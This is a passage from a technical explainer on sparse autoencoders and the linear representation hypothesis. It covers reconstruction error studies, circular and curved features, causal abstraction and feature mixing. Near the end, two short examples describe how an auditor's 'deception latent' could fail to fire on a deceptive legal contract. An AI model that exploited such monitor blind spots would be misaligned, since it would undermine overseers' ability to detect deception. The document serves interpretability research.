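A small change in loss is weaker evidence of a faithful reconstruction than a small KL divergence between the original and altered networks' predictions. Suppose the original network divides its probability equally between the correct next word and "Paris", and the altered network divides it equally between the correct word and "Rome". The loss is the same, although the predictions differ. *ScopeSAE* (2026) even reports reconstructions with which the network predicts the next token better than it does with the unmodified activations, so these reconstructions must have changed the network's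 computation.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in the reconstruction error of published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

One regression predicted the error's squared length from the activation:

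‖e‖² ≈ a·x + constant

A linear regression of the reconstruction error's size on the activations accounted for 70 to 95 percent of the variation in most cases, and for less in the first and last few layers. If the error were symmetric noise of constant size, the regression would account for almost none of the variation. Econometricians similarly regress squared residuals on the predictors to detect errors whose size varies systematically.

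Missing features would explain why a linear probe can predict the squared length of the error. Suppose the SAE lacks a feature whose strength is either 0 or 3. When the feature is present, it adds 9 to the squared length. A probe with weight 3 along the feature's direction also gives 9 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. If many missing features have nearly perpendicular directions, one probe can add up their contributions. A predictable error length is therefore evidence that the dictionary is incomplete, but it fits well with linear features.

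A second regression used a matrix B to predict the whole error vector, e ≈ Bx. It explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Even pure noise would be partly predictable, because x contains the error. If the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction overall, the share of the error's variance that the best linear map predicts must be at least the error's share of the activation's variance. For an SAE that leaves 25 percent of the activation's variance unexplained, the minimum is 25 percent. The typical figure in the paper, about half, is well above the minimum for noise.

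Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error. They compared SAEs of different widths for one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents. The total unexplained share of variance followed the curve

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of latents. The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122. These fits give the following breakdown:

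| Number of latents | Total unexplained | Nonlinear error | Linear error that remains at any width | Linear error that shrinks with width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.2% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 12.2% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 12.2% | 6.4% | 0% |

The last row assumes that both trends continue for SAEs larger than those measured. In some other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat as the SAEs grew. Larger SAEs also made their worst errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

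Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error matter to the network, so the nonlinear part is not just harmless noise. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps restored slightly more than expected.

They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are in the direction expected if the nonlinear error contained fewer missing features, but they are modest, and the SAE still explained 41 percent of the variance in the supposedly nonlinear error.

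### Rival causes

Each pattern has more than one possible cause, and only some of those causes contradict the sparse linear model.

| Pattern | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| The error does more harm than evenly spread noise of equal length | Missing features; activations concentrated in a few directions; a training objective that ignores how the network uses each direction |
| The activation predicts the error's length | Missing rare features; shrunken strengths |
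| The activation linearly predicts the error vector | Missing features; shrunken strengths; a dense component with no sparse description; noise that x already contains |
| A nonlinear error remains as the SAE grows | A weak encoder; too few active latents; inaccurate directions; nonlinear structure in the network |
| The error grows or changes on unfamiliar text | Missing features of the new domain; latents that respond to different things there |

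Missing features are the cause of reconstruction error with the most direct support. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, and compared them with general-purpose SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance, and their errors were harder to predict linearly, as one would expect if they had captured features that the general SAEs lacked. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the text, since training used 49 million tokens from a corpus of roughly 50 million. The result is therefore weak support for their suggestion that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature its domain requires. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) uses a more direct approach, training a second SAE on the errors that an existing one makes in a new domain. If the second SAE can reconstruct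 those errors sparsely on fresh text, the first one probably lacked features.

The error does not reveal every missing feature, however. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the residual must satisfy when a dictionary minimizes the usual loss. Take a missing feature that is present with strength 1 on a tenth of inputs, and set the sparsity penalty λ to 0.1. If the feature occurs independently of a given latent, the best dictionary can leave it in the residual as long as the cosine between their directions is between −0.5 and about 0.06. Now suppose the feature is "labrador" and the latent is "dog", so the feature never occurs without the latent. The cosine must then equal that upper limit. Otherwise, the loss falls if the dictionary mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even when the two directions are perpendicular.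 A search of the residual could easily overlook a feature that the dictionary has absorbed in this way.

Researchers can also use Dorrell's conditions to detect when data is unsuitable for an SAE. A GPT-2 small SAE trained on web text violated the residual condition most clearly on code. Latents that responded to formatting or byte-level information in web text responded to whitespace in code, and the residual contained structure that the dictionary could usefully have captured.

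Shrinkage explains only part of the predictable error. If an SAE returned 0.9x for every activation x, the error would be 0.1x, which is perfectly predictable and points in the same direction as x. Engels and colleagues found that the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, so it contained more than uniform shrinkage. They also found that reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, whereas O'Neill and colleagues measured almost no shrinkage in SAEs from the same collection. These findings are compatible because a reconstruction that misses part of an activation can be shorter without being shrunk. If it captures 80 percent of the activation's squared length and the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, its length is √0.8, or about 89 percent, of the activation's, and stretching it would increase the error.

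Uneven shrinkage is harder to correct. In an example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), two features that share dimensions with others shrink in strength, one from 1.0 to 0.2 and the other from 0.8 to 0, while a third stays at 0.5. The third feature then wrongly appears strongest in the SAE's output, and multiplying all the strengths by the same factor can't restore the order.

"Nonlinear error" is the part of the error that no linear map from x predicts, and it is not in itself evidence that the network stores features nonlinearly. Because an SAE's encoder is nonlinear, its own mistakes can end up there, and Engels and colleagues suspect that they make up most of it. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the nonlinear error correlated strongly with noise added to the reconstructions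 of these activations (0.90) and only weakly with noise added to the activations themselves (0.14).

The method worked less well on sums of random directions, where it found nonlinear error although the simulation contained none. The earlier example of three feature directions at 120° to each other shows how this can happen. Suppose the features are rare and never occur together, and the SAE has learned only two of them. When the third is present, the SAE outputs zero and the error is the whole missing feature. The best linear map predicts only about two-thirds of this error, because it can't separate the overlapping directions. The remaining third would count as nonlinear, even though the missing feature is a single direction.

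This artefact probably does not explain most of the nonlinear error in Gemma. In the simulation, the false nonlinear error rose and then fell as the researchers removed more directions from the reconstruction, whereas the nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers hardly changed as the number of latents grew 64-fold.

A weak encoder, the source of the amortization gap, doesn't explain much of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a search method called gradient pursuit. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error fell only from 12.2 to 11.7 percent of the activation's variance. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear error, which suggests that the sparsity limit is partly responsible. Inaccurate directions and truly nonlinear structure remain possible causes, and these experiments do not separate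 them.

### Why a low error does not certify the model

A low total error may reflect success in only one direction. Let w be the share of variance in the direction where activations vary most, and let u₁ and u₂ be the unexplained shares in that direction and in all the others. The total unexplained share is

u = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂

When an SAE rebuilds the main direction almost perfectly, u₁ is close to zero and u₂ is about u/(1 − w). One dictionary from Delisle and Tan, trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, explained 99.96 percent of the variance, but its total error, u, understated the error in the other directions, u₂, about 890-fold.

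Delisle and Tan also checked published SAEs. The error outside the main direction was typically 2.1 times the reported error in Gemma Scope 2 and almost 99 times in Qwen Scope. Excluding the roughly 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths lowered the Qwen Scope ratio to about 1.03. The ratio was at most about 1.05 in the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which Engels and colleagues used, so the problem hardly affects their results. Where it occurs, researchers can remove the main direction before training and add it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error in the other directions by 34 percent.

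Even a low error in every direction would not show that the method's assumptions hold. As with the circle described earlier, adding latents can lower the error even when a feature is not a single direction. Dorrell notes that, with no limit on width, one optimal solution gives each data point its own latent. Each input would then activate a single latent, and the error could be made as small as desired. An SAE can also explain much of the variance with the wrong directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test in which an SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features.

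Simulation can expose faults that reconstruction error may miss. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents and compared their effect on the network with that of real ones, much as in a posterior predictive check. Artificial activations that matched some statistical and geometric properties of the latents behaved more like real ones than simple mixtures did. But real activations are surrounded by plateaus, regions where small changes hardly affect the output, and the artificial ones lacked them. The network therefore responds to some property of real activations that this description of the latents omits, and reconstruction error would not have detected the omission.

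## Testing whether features are single directions

An SAE's nonlinear error doesn't show whether the network stores anything nonlinearly. Researchers get a clearer answer by choosing one feature, such as the day of the week, and looking at the shape its values form in activation space. If the feature is a single direction, its values lie along a line. The values of some features form circles or more complicated curves instead. How strongly this counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on which version of the hypothesis one holds.

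### The strong and the weak hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes the strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction from the weak claim that some features are. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one much more speculative.

A single feature that is not a direction is enough to refute the strong hypothesis. The weak hypothesis requires only one feature to be a direction, so it is nearly useless to an auditor. Someone who relies on a deception latent needs deception to be a direction in that particular model, and finding linear features elsewhere doesn't establish that.

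Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find that most papers that invoke the hypothesis mean the weak version, which covers only some features. Its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover. In the comments on the 2024 post, Smith mentions that defenders of the strong version can similarly avoid counterexamples by adopting a vaguer definition of "feature". Lee and colleagues would instead test one feature at a time, after fixing the model, the layer, the definition of the feature, the input distribution and the acceptable error.

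Whether a feature appears to be linear can depend on how researchers define it. The survey describes a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, which looked like evidence that the network stored this information nonlinearly. When researchers instead trained the probes to distinguish "my" stones from "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent.

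### Storing a feature and reading it

A network can also store a feature linearly without the feature being linearly readable, or the reverse. Garg and colleagues separate these two claims and point out that the direction used to store a feature may differ from the direction used to read it.

Suppose the feature "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) measures the cat feature exactly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. But adding the probe to an activation raises the strength of "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers that of "happy" by about 0.94. A researcher who steers a network with a probe's weights may therefore change features that the probe doesn't measure.

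A successful linear probe also doesn't show that a feature's values lie on a line. If a quantity t produces the activation (t, t²), a linear probe can read t exactly from the first coordinate, even though the activations follow a parabola. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. To continue a text with lines of fixed width, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. A linear probe predicted this count with an R squared of 0.985, although the activations that represent it follow a curve.

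Testing for a single direction means measuring how the activation varies with the count, rather than reading the count from the activation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150. If a single direction represented the count, one dimension would capture all the variation among these averages. Capturing 95 percent of it took six dimensions, and the averages formed a twisting curve.

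### When a feature needs more than one dimension

A feature that fills a plane might still be two ordinary features side by side, as latitude and longitude might be. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, a paper with the same lead author as the study of SAE error, propose a definition that rules out such cases. They treat a feature f as a function that assigns a list of numbers to every input on which it is active. They then rotate and shift these lists and split the coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift meets at least one of two conditions:

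- It is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- It is a mixture, meaning that the inputs fall into two non-overlapping sets, and b is always zero in one of them.

A feature for a dog's breed would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction, because only one breed is present at a time. A feature that meets neither condition is irreducible.

Points on a circle can still be separable, meaning they can be split into independent features that each lie along a single direction. For example, if the four seasons were equally common and sat at the corners of a square, each corner would be one combination of two independent yes-or-no features.

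Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

S(f) = minimum, over rotations, of I(a; b)

M(f) = maximum, over v and c, of the probability that |v·f + c| < ε √(average of (v·f + c)²)

The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits you learn about b from knowing a. The separability index S is zero for a separable feature. The mixture index M is the largest share of active inputs that fits inside a thin straight band. The band's width depends on ε, which the paper sets to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M. For a two-dimensional feature, the paper estimates S by trying 1,000 angles and counting points on a 40-by-40 grid, and it uses gradient descent to find the band that holds the most active inputs.

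Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidate features that span a plane. An SAE should cover such a plane with many latents, with neighbouring ones pointing in similar directions. If it used only two, both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The researchers therefore grouped about 25,000 latents from one layer of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions. They rebuilt activations from each cluster alone and scored the planes in which the rebuilt activations varied most.

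Three of the 1,000 clusters contained circles that the researchers had already spotted by eye. These circles showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order, and their clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for weekdays and months. "Winter" activated a region between December and January. But after inspecting roughly 2,000 of Mistral's clusters, the researchers found no other clearly irreducible feature. They can't say whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them, for instance because most have more than two dimensions.

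### Seven weekdays and seven latents

Suppose the seven weekdays are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle of radius one. As on the earlier circle, any single direction through the centre captures half of the variance. Suppose also that an SAE has seven latents, each pointing at one day. The dot product of a latent's direction with an activation is 1 on its own day and at most 0.62 on any other, so a ReLU encoder with a suitable threshold activates exactly one latent per day.

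| Check | Result for the seven latents |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 |
| Explained variance | 100% |
| Average number of active latents (L0) | 1 |
| What each latent responds to | One weekday |
| Dimensions that the seven directions span | 2 |
| Cosines between pairs of directions | 0.62, −0.22 or −0.90 |

Every standard measure is perfect, and each latent looks monosemantic. The training loss is also lower for this solution than for four latents along the positive and negative axes. Those four would rebuild every point too, but their strengths would add up to about 1.27 on average instead of 1. Only the last two rows of the table show a problem. Seven unrelated features in a wide layer would normally point in nearly perpendicular directions and span seven dimensions.

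The two indices give mixed evidence on this example. S is about 1.95 bits, far from zero, but M is 0.29 because a line through any two of the points contains two-sevenths of the inputs. The exact definition also counts any finite set of separate points as a mixture, so it matters whether anything lies between the days. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday". The activations moved along the circle towards Monday for the early phrase and towards Wednesday for the late one, as they should if the model represents time as continuous.

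The fact that the days of the week lie in a plane does not by itself show that they form a single two-dimensional feature, because superposition can also put unrelated features in a plane, as it did with five features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The order of the days around the circle is better evidence, because only one of the 360 possible arrangements of seven items around a circle, counting rotations and reflections as the same, is the calendar order.

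The strongest evidence comes from changing the circle and observing the output. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. On a circle, adding two days is a rotation by about 103°, whatever the starting day. Describing the same computation with seven separate latents would require a rule for each of the 49 combinations of day and number.

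They fitted a probe that maps activations to points on a circle, moved the point for the stated day to another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire layer from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the answer depended on the angle. The plane they had found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as the fitted probe at the layer it came from, and far better than the probe when both were applied two layers earlier.

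These experiments show that the plane is enough to set the day the model starts from. They don't show that everything outside the plane has no effect, because the intervention replaced it with an average. Finding a circle also doesn't prove that a model uses it for a given task. GPT-2 had the circles too, but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

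The circular features refute the claim that every feature has one dimension. They are consistent with additivity, because a point in a plane is still a sum of vectors along two directions, and Engels and colleagues call their features linear in that sense.

### Curves and onions

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the same pattern with a longer curve. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that each respond to a different range of counts. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and their combination reproduces the curve well, apart from slight kinks near each latent's direction. When the team replaced the part of the activation in the six-dimensional space with its average at another count, the model changed where it broke the line.

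Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of one object, but the curve makes the computation easier to follow. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a fixed offset. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. Describing the same step latent by latent breaks it into many small interactions, and they call this added complexity a "complexity tax". They found the curve because they already knew which quantity to look for, and they expect finding such curves to be much harder for concepts without an obvious scale.

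Small recurrent networks provide a more serious exception. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep what they remember in a single vector. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained them to repeat up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30. A separate direction for every symbol in every position would require 270 directions, and the smaller networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions. They used size instead. In simplified form, the memory is

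h = s₁e(first symbol) + s₂e(second symbol) + …

where e gives each symbol one direction, whatever its position, and the scales s₁, s₂ and so on shrink quickly. The number 472 stores three digits in a similar way. To read the 7, one first has to identify and remove the 4. The network likewise outputs the largest symbol, subtracts it and moves on to the next, so Csordás and colleagues compare the memory to an onion.

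They tested three hypotheses by trying to change one symbol in the stored sequence without disturbing the others. The table gives the success rates.

| Dimensions in the memory | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each position has its own subspace | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Each pair of neighbours has its own subspace | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
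| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion works. Neither a linear probe nor a small nonlinear network could read the whole sequence from the 64-dimensional memory in one step. The simplified memory still counts as linear storage under Garg and colleagues' definition, because it is a weighted sum of vectors, but linear readout fails because the same symbol in two positions points in the same direction.

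In the largest networks, shown in the right-hand columns, the onion intervention succeeds 94 percent of the time even though an ordinary linear account works perfectly. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that a network uses the scheme the intervention assumes. The evidence for the onion also comes from small networks of an older type doing one simple task. Csordás and colleagues suspect that something like it could arise in transformers, the design behind current language models, but they did not test this.

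Lee and colleagues list later cases in larger models. Researchers have reported that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit addition as spirals, and that Llama 3 70B does the same for the elements of the periodic table. In another study, a linear map from subject to object worked for pairs that often occur together in training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The second result is weaker evidence, because failing to find a linear map does not show what the model does instead.

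The survey's list of successes is longer and includes sentiment, gender (as in "king" and "queen"), truthfulness and political leaning. Neither list measures what share of a model's features are directions, because researchers choose which features to test and have mostly used methods designed to find directions.

### Why a looser assumption is no cure

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why letting a method search for any shape at all fails as a way to handle any features that are not directions. The paper studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations so that certain coordinates should hold the algorithm's intermediate values. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with values from a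 run on another input and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
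2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can act as a lookup table that gives each input the intermediate value the algorithm would compute. After a swap, the map only has to select an activation that leads to the required answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

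Their experiments went further than the theorem by showing that flexible maps also matched networks that could not do the task. In one task, the model had to identify who receives something. If Juana and Kristi are together and Kristi gives something away, the answer is Juana. With a nonlinear map, Pythia models with random weights matched a proposed algorithm on 100 percent of swaps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect results at every stage of training. Results with linear maps roughly followed the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear representation in this case, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally.

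In the terms used earlier for explanation classes, an unlimited map lowers the residual risk to zero for nearly every explanation. The test then has no severity, because a false algorithm would pass as easily as a true one. Testing on new data partly helps. The learned maps failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that they had memorized names instead of finding a general pattern. But they did generalize to new sentences built from familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed the problem.

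Testing a specific nonlinear shape avoids much of this difficulty because its predictions can fail. A circle for the weekdays specifies in advance where each day should lie, and the onion's scales follow a short formula. When Csordás and colleagues fixed two of the scaling parameters instead of fitting them, the onion intervention's success rate in the 64-dimensional network fell from 87 to 21 percent. An auditor who doubts that a feature is a direction will therefore learn more from testing a particular alternative than from allowing every alternative at once.

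### Which representations count as the same

The definition of a feature also differs between versions of the hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims.

| Version | What a feature is | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | A vector to add to an activation | Steering |
| Decoding | A rule that turns an activation into a number | Linear probes |
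| Superposition | One term in a weighted sum | SAEs |
| Subspace | A line, a plane or a larger flat space | The weekday circle |

They distinguish members of this family by the group of changes to the activations that leave the representation "the same". In mathematics, a group is a collection of changes that can be combined and undone. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation in the cat example and adjust the next layer to keep the network's output unchanged. The cat direction becomes (2, 0), but its probe becomes (0.5, −0.75). The first coordinate has doubled in the direction and halved in the probe, even though software stores both as lists of two numbers. A claim that the probe and the steering vector are similar therefore depends on the coordinates and needs an argument for choosing them.

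Stretching one axis of the weekday circle threefold turns it into an ellipse. The best single direction then captures 90 percent of the variance instead of half, but representing the days still takes two dimensions. All invertible linear changes preserve this dimension count, but only rotations, shifts and uniform scaling preserve the one-half figure.

Yao and colleagues want researchers to state which changes to the vectors their conclusion holds under, and they argue that the network's design limits the choice. For example, an attention head compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, through their dot products. Stretching all the keys along one direction and shrinking the queries to match can change the angles among the keys while leaving every output the same, so those angles can't be a property of the function the network computes.

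One objection is that an auditor examines a single trained network, which has definite angles and lengths. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that these measurements describe only that network until someone reproduces them in other training runs. A claim about that one network may be enough for an audit of a single deployed model.

The irreducibility test can mistake two ordinary features with overlapping directions for one irreducible feature, because it considers only rotations and shifts. For example, two independent features might have strengths that vary uniformly between 0 and 1. If their directions are perpendicular, the activations fill a square, and S is zero. If the directions are 60° apart, the activations fill a rhombus. No rotation makes the rhombus's coordinates independent, so the test would report an irreducible feature. Minimizing S over all invertible linear maps would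 correct this error. The weekday circle would still count as inseparable, because no such map makes its two coordinates independent.

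## Testing whether the sparsity assumption fits

Sparse methods also assume that only a few features are active on any one input, whether those features are lines, planes or curves. The network may instead use a large share of its features at once, so that no sparse description fits it well. Even if the network's features are sparse, the SAE may activate more or fewer latents than the network has active features. An SAE's L0 can't show whether either problem is present, because the researcher sets it. Most of the available tests check whether L0 is set correctly and assume that the network's features are sparse.

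### What each SAE design assumes

An SAE's encoder computes scores v = Wx + b, one for each latent, and a second step determines which latents are active. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, and a TopK SAE keeps the K highest on each input. A BatchTopK SAE pools the scores from a batch of inputs and keeps the highest, with an average of K per input, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and keeps any score above it.

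Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that this step also contains an assumption about where concepts lie in activation space. They describe it as a projection, which replaces v with the nearest point in an allowed set S:

z = the point π in S that minimizes ‖π − v‖²

For a ReLU SAE, S contains every list without negative entries. The nearest such list to (2, −1, 0.5) is (2, 0, 0.5). For a TopK SAE with K = 1, the lists in S must also have at most one nonzero entry, so the nearest list to (2, −1, 0.5) is (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones, where a one marks a latent that passed its threshold.

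The choice of S shapes each latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which it is active. A latent can be monosemantic only if its receptive field covers its own concept and excludes the others. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent is active when its score exceeds a fixed value, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. These designs assume a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the rest. In a TopK SAE, a latent must outscore other latents to be active. If the encoder has no bias terms, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so only the activation's angle matters. TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

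Hindupur and colleagues point out that a concept can correspond to a direction and still not be linearly separable from other concepts. For example, if three concepts lie along one direction at lengths 1, 2 and 3, a flat boundary can isolate the shortest or the longest, but not the middle one. A TopK SAE without biases would activate the same latents for all three.

| Design | Number of active latents | Assumption about concepts |
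|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Varies; a penalty limits the average | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | At most K on every input | Concepts differ in angle and need equally many latents |
| BatchTopK | K on average | Flat boundaries, because after training it uses one fixed threshold for all latents |
| JumpReLU | Varies; each latent has its own threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |

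The BatchTopK row applies the same argument to a design that Hindupur and colleagues did not test.

### Data that break the designs

Hindupur and colleagues tested separability with clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept and the clusters lay at different distances from the centre. A straight line could isolate the distant clusters but not the near ones. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a concept's examples and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a distant cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK could in theory handle some of these cases, but its best latents did only moderately well on both clusters.

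A second data set had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had similar total variance but filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs used the same number of latents for each cluster, and they left more than 20 percent of a cluster's variance unexplained until K exceeded that cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the clusters with more dimensions.

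The same problems appeared in trained networks, though less clearly. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, the representations of different parts of speech occupied different numbers of dimensions, and TopK needed a different K to explain 95 percent of the variance in each. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents for different parts of speech reached their highest F1 at different sparsity levels.

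Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE for both properties, called SpaDE. It replaces the linear scores with distances to learned points in activation space, called prototypes:

z = the nearest point to −λ(‖x − w₁‖², ‖x − w₂‖², …) among lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1

Here wⱼ is the prototype of latent j, and λ is a scaling factor. A single latent is active if one prototype is much closer than the rest, and several are active if their prototypes are about equally close. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the near and the distant cluster. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, SpaDE had the most monosemantic latents for all ten image classes, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and petrol pumps.

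SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it split one of the toy clusters in two. The experiments used only mutually exclusive concepts, but a text can be both in French and about dogs. The strengths of SpaDE's latents always add to one, so one can increase only if others decrease, which is an odd constraint for features that vary independently. The results are good evidence that the choice of SAE affects which concepts a researcher finds, but weaker evidence about how often ReLU or TopK SAEs miss concepts in language models, where features overlap and nobody knows their true arrangement.

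### Why a shortage of latents mixes features

Even when the features suit the design, an SAE with too few latents can go wrong. In the "dog" and "labrador" example, suppose the features are perpendicular and have strength 1, three-quarters of the inputs with "dog" lack "labrador", and the SAE has one latent and no bias terms. If the latent points along "dog", it misses "labrador" on a quarter of these inputs, and its average squared error is 0.25. If it leans about 17° towards "labrador", the average error falls to 0.17, the minimum. The reconstruction loss therefore favours a latent that mixes the two features.

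*Feature Hedging* (2025) names this effect. In its example with one latent and two such features, the loss has a single minimum, which lies between the direction of the general feature and the sum of the two features. When features tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative component of the other feature, and a stronger sparsity penalty does not remove it. An SAE with enough latents learned the true features despite the correlation. Hedging differs from feature absorption, in which a specialized latent carries part of a more general feature because this lowers the sparsity penalty.

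Narrow dictionaries may still be useful. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their additive model, a dictionary too small for all the features approximately recovers the most common ones. This is compatible with hedging, since the leaning latent in the example still has a cosine of 0.96 with "dog". Their theorem requires the SAE to allow as many active latents as the network has active features, although their simulations suggest the two numbers need not match exactly. If missing features outnumber the known ones a hundredfold, as Olah roughly guesses, some hedging is likely even in very large dictionaries.

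Even a wide dictionary can run short of latents if too few may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2, meaning two active latents per input on average, learned all five features exactly. Another SAE started at this correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of the first. When the correlations were negative, the added components were negative too.

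Negative components are a particular worry for an auditor, because most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together. Suppose a latent for deception has a weight of 0.98 on deception and −0.2 on legal language, in both its encoder and its decoder. A deceptive contract with deception at strength 1 and legal language at strength 4 would score 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, so the latent might stay inactive on the unusual combination that the auditor wanted to catch.

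Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built a larger model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, the mixing affected every latent. Yet this faulty SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE with all the correct directions and the same L0 (4.88). Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, so if they did find the correct dictionary for a language model, such a plot could lead them to reject it.

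### Finding the right L0

Since reconstruction can favour the wrong dictionary, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for mixing in the decoder instead. If each latent points along one feature, most latents should be nearly perpendicular to any given activation, because their features are absent from it. If latents mix many features, more of them will partly line up with it. The diagnostic takes a batch of N inputs and computes

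sₙ = the (n × N)th largest value of dⱼ·(x − c), over all inputs x in the batch and all latents j

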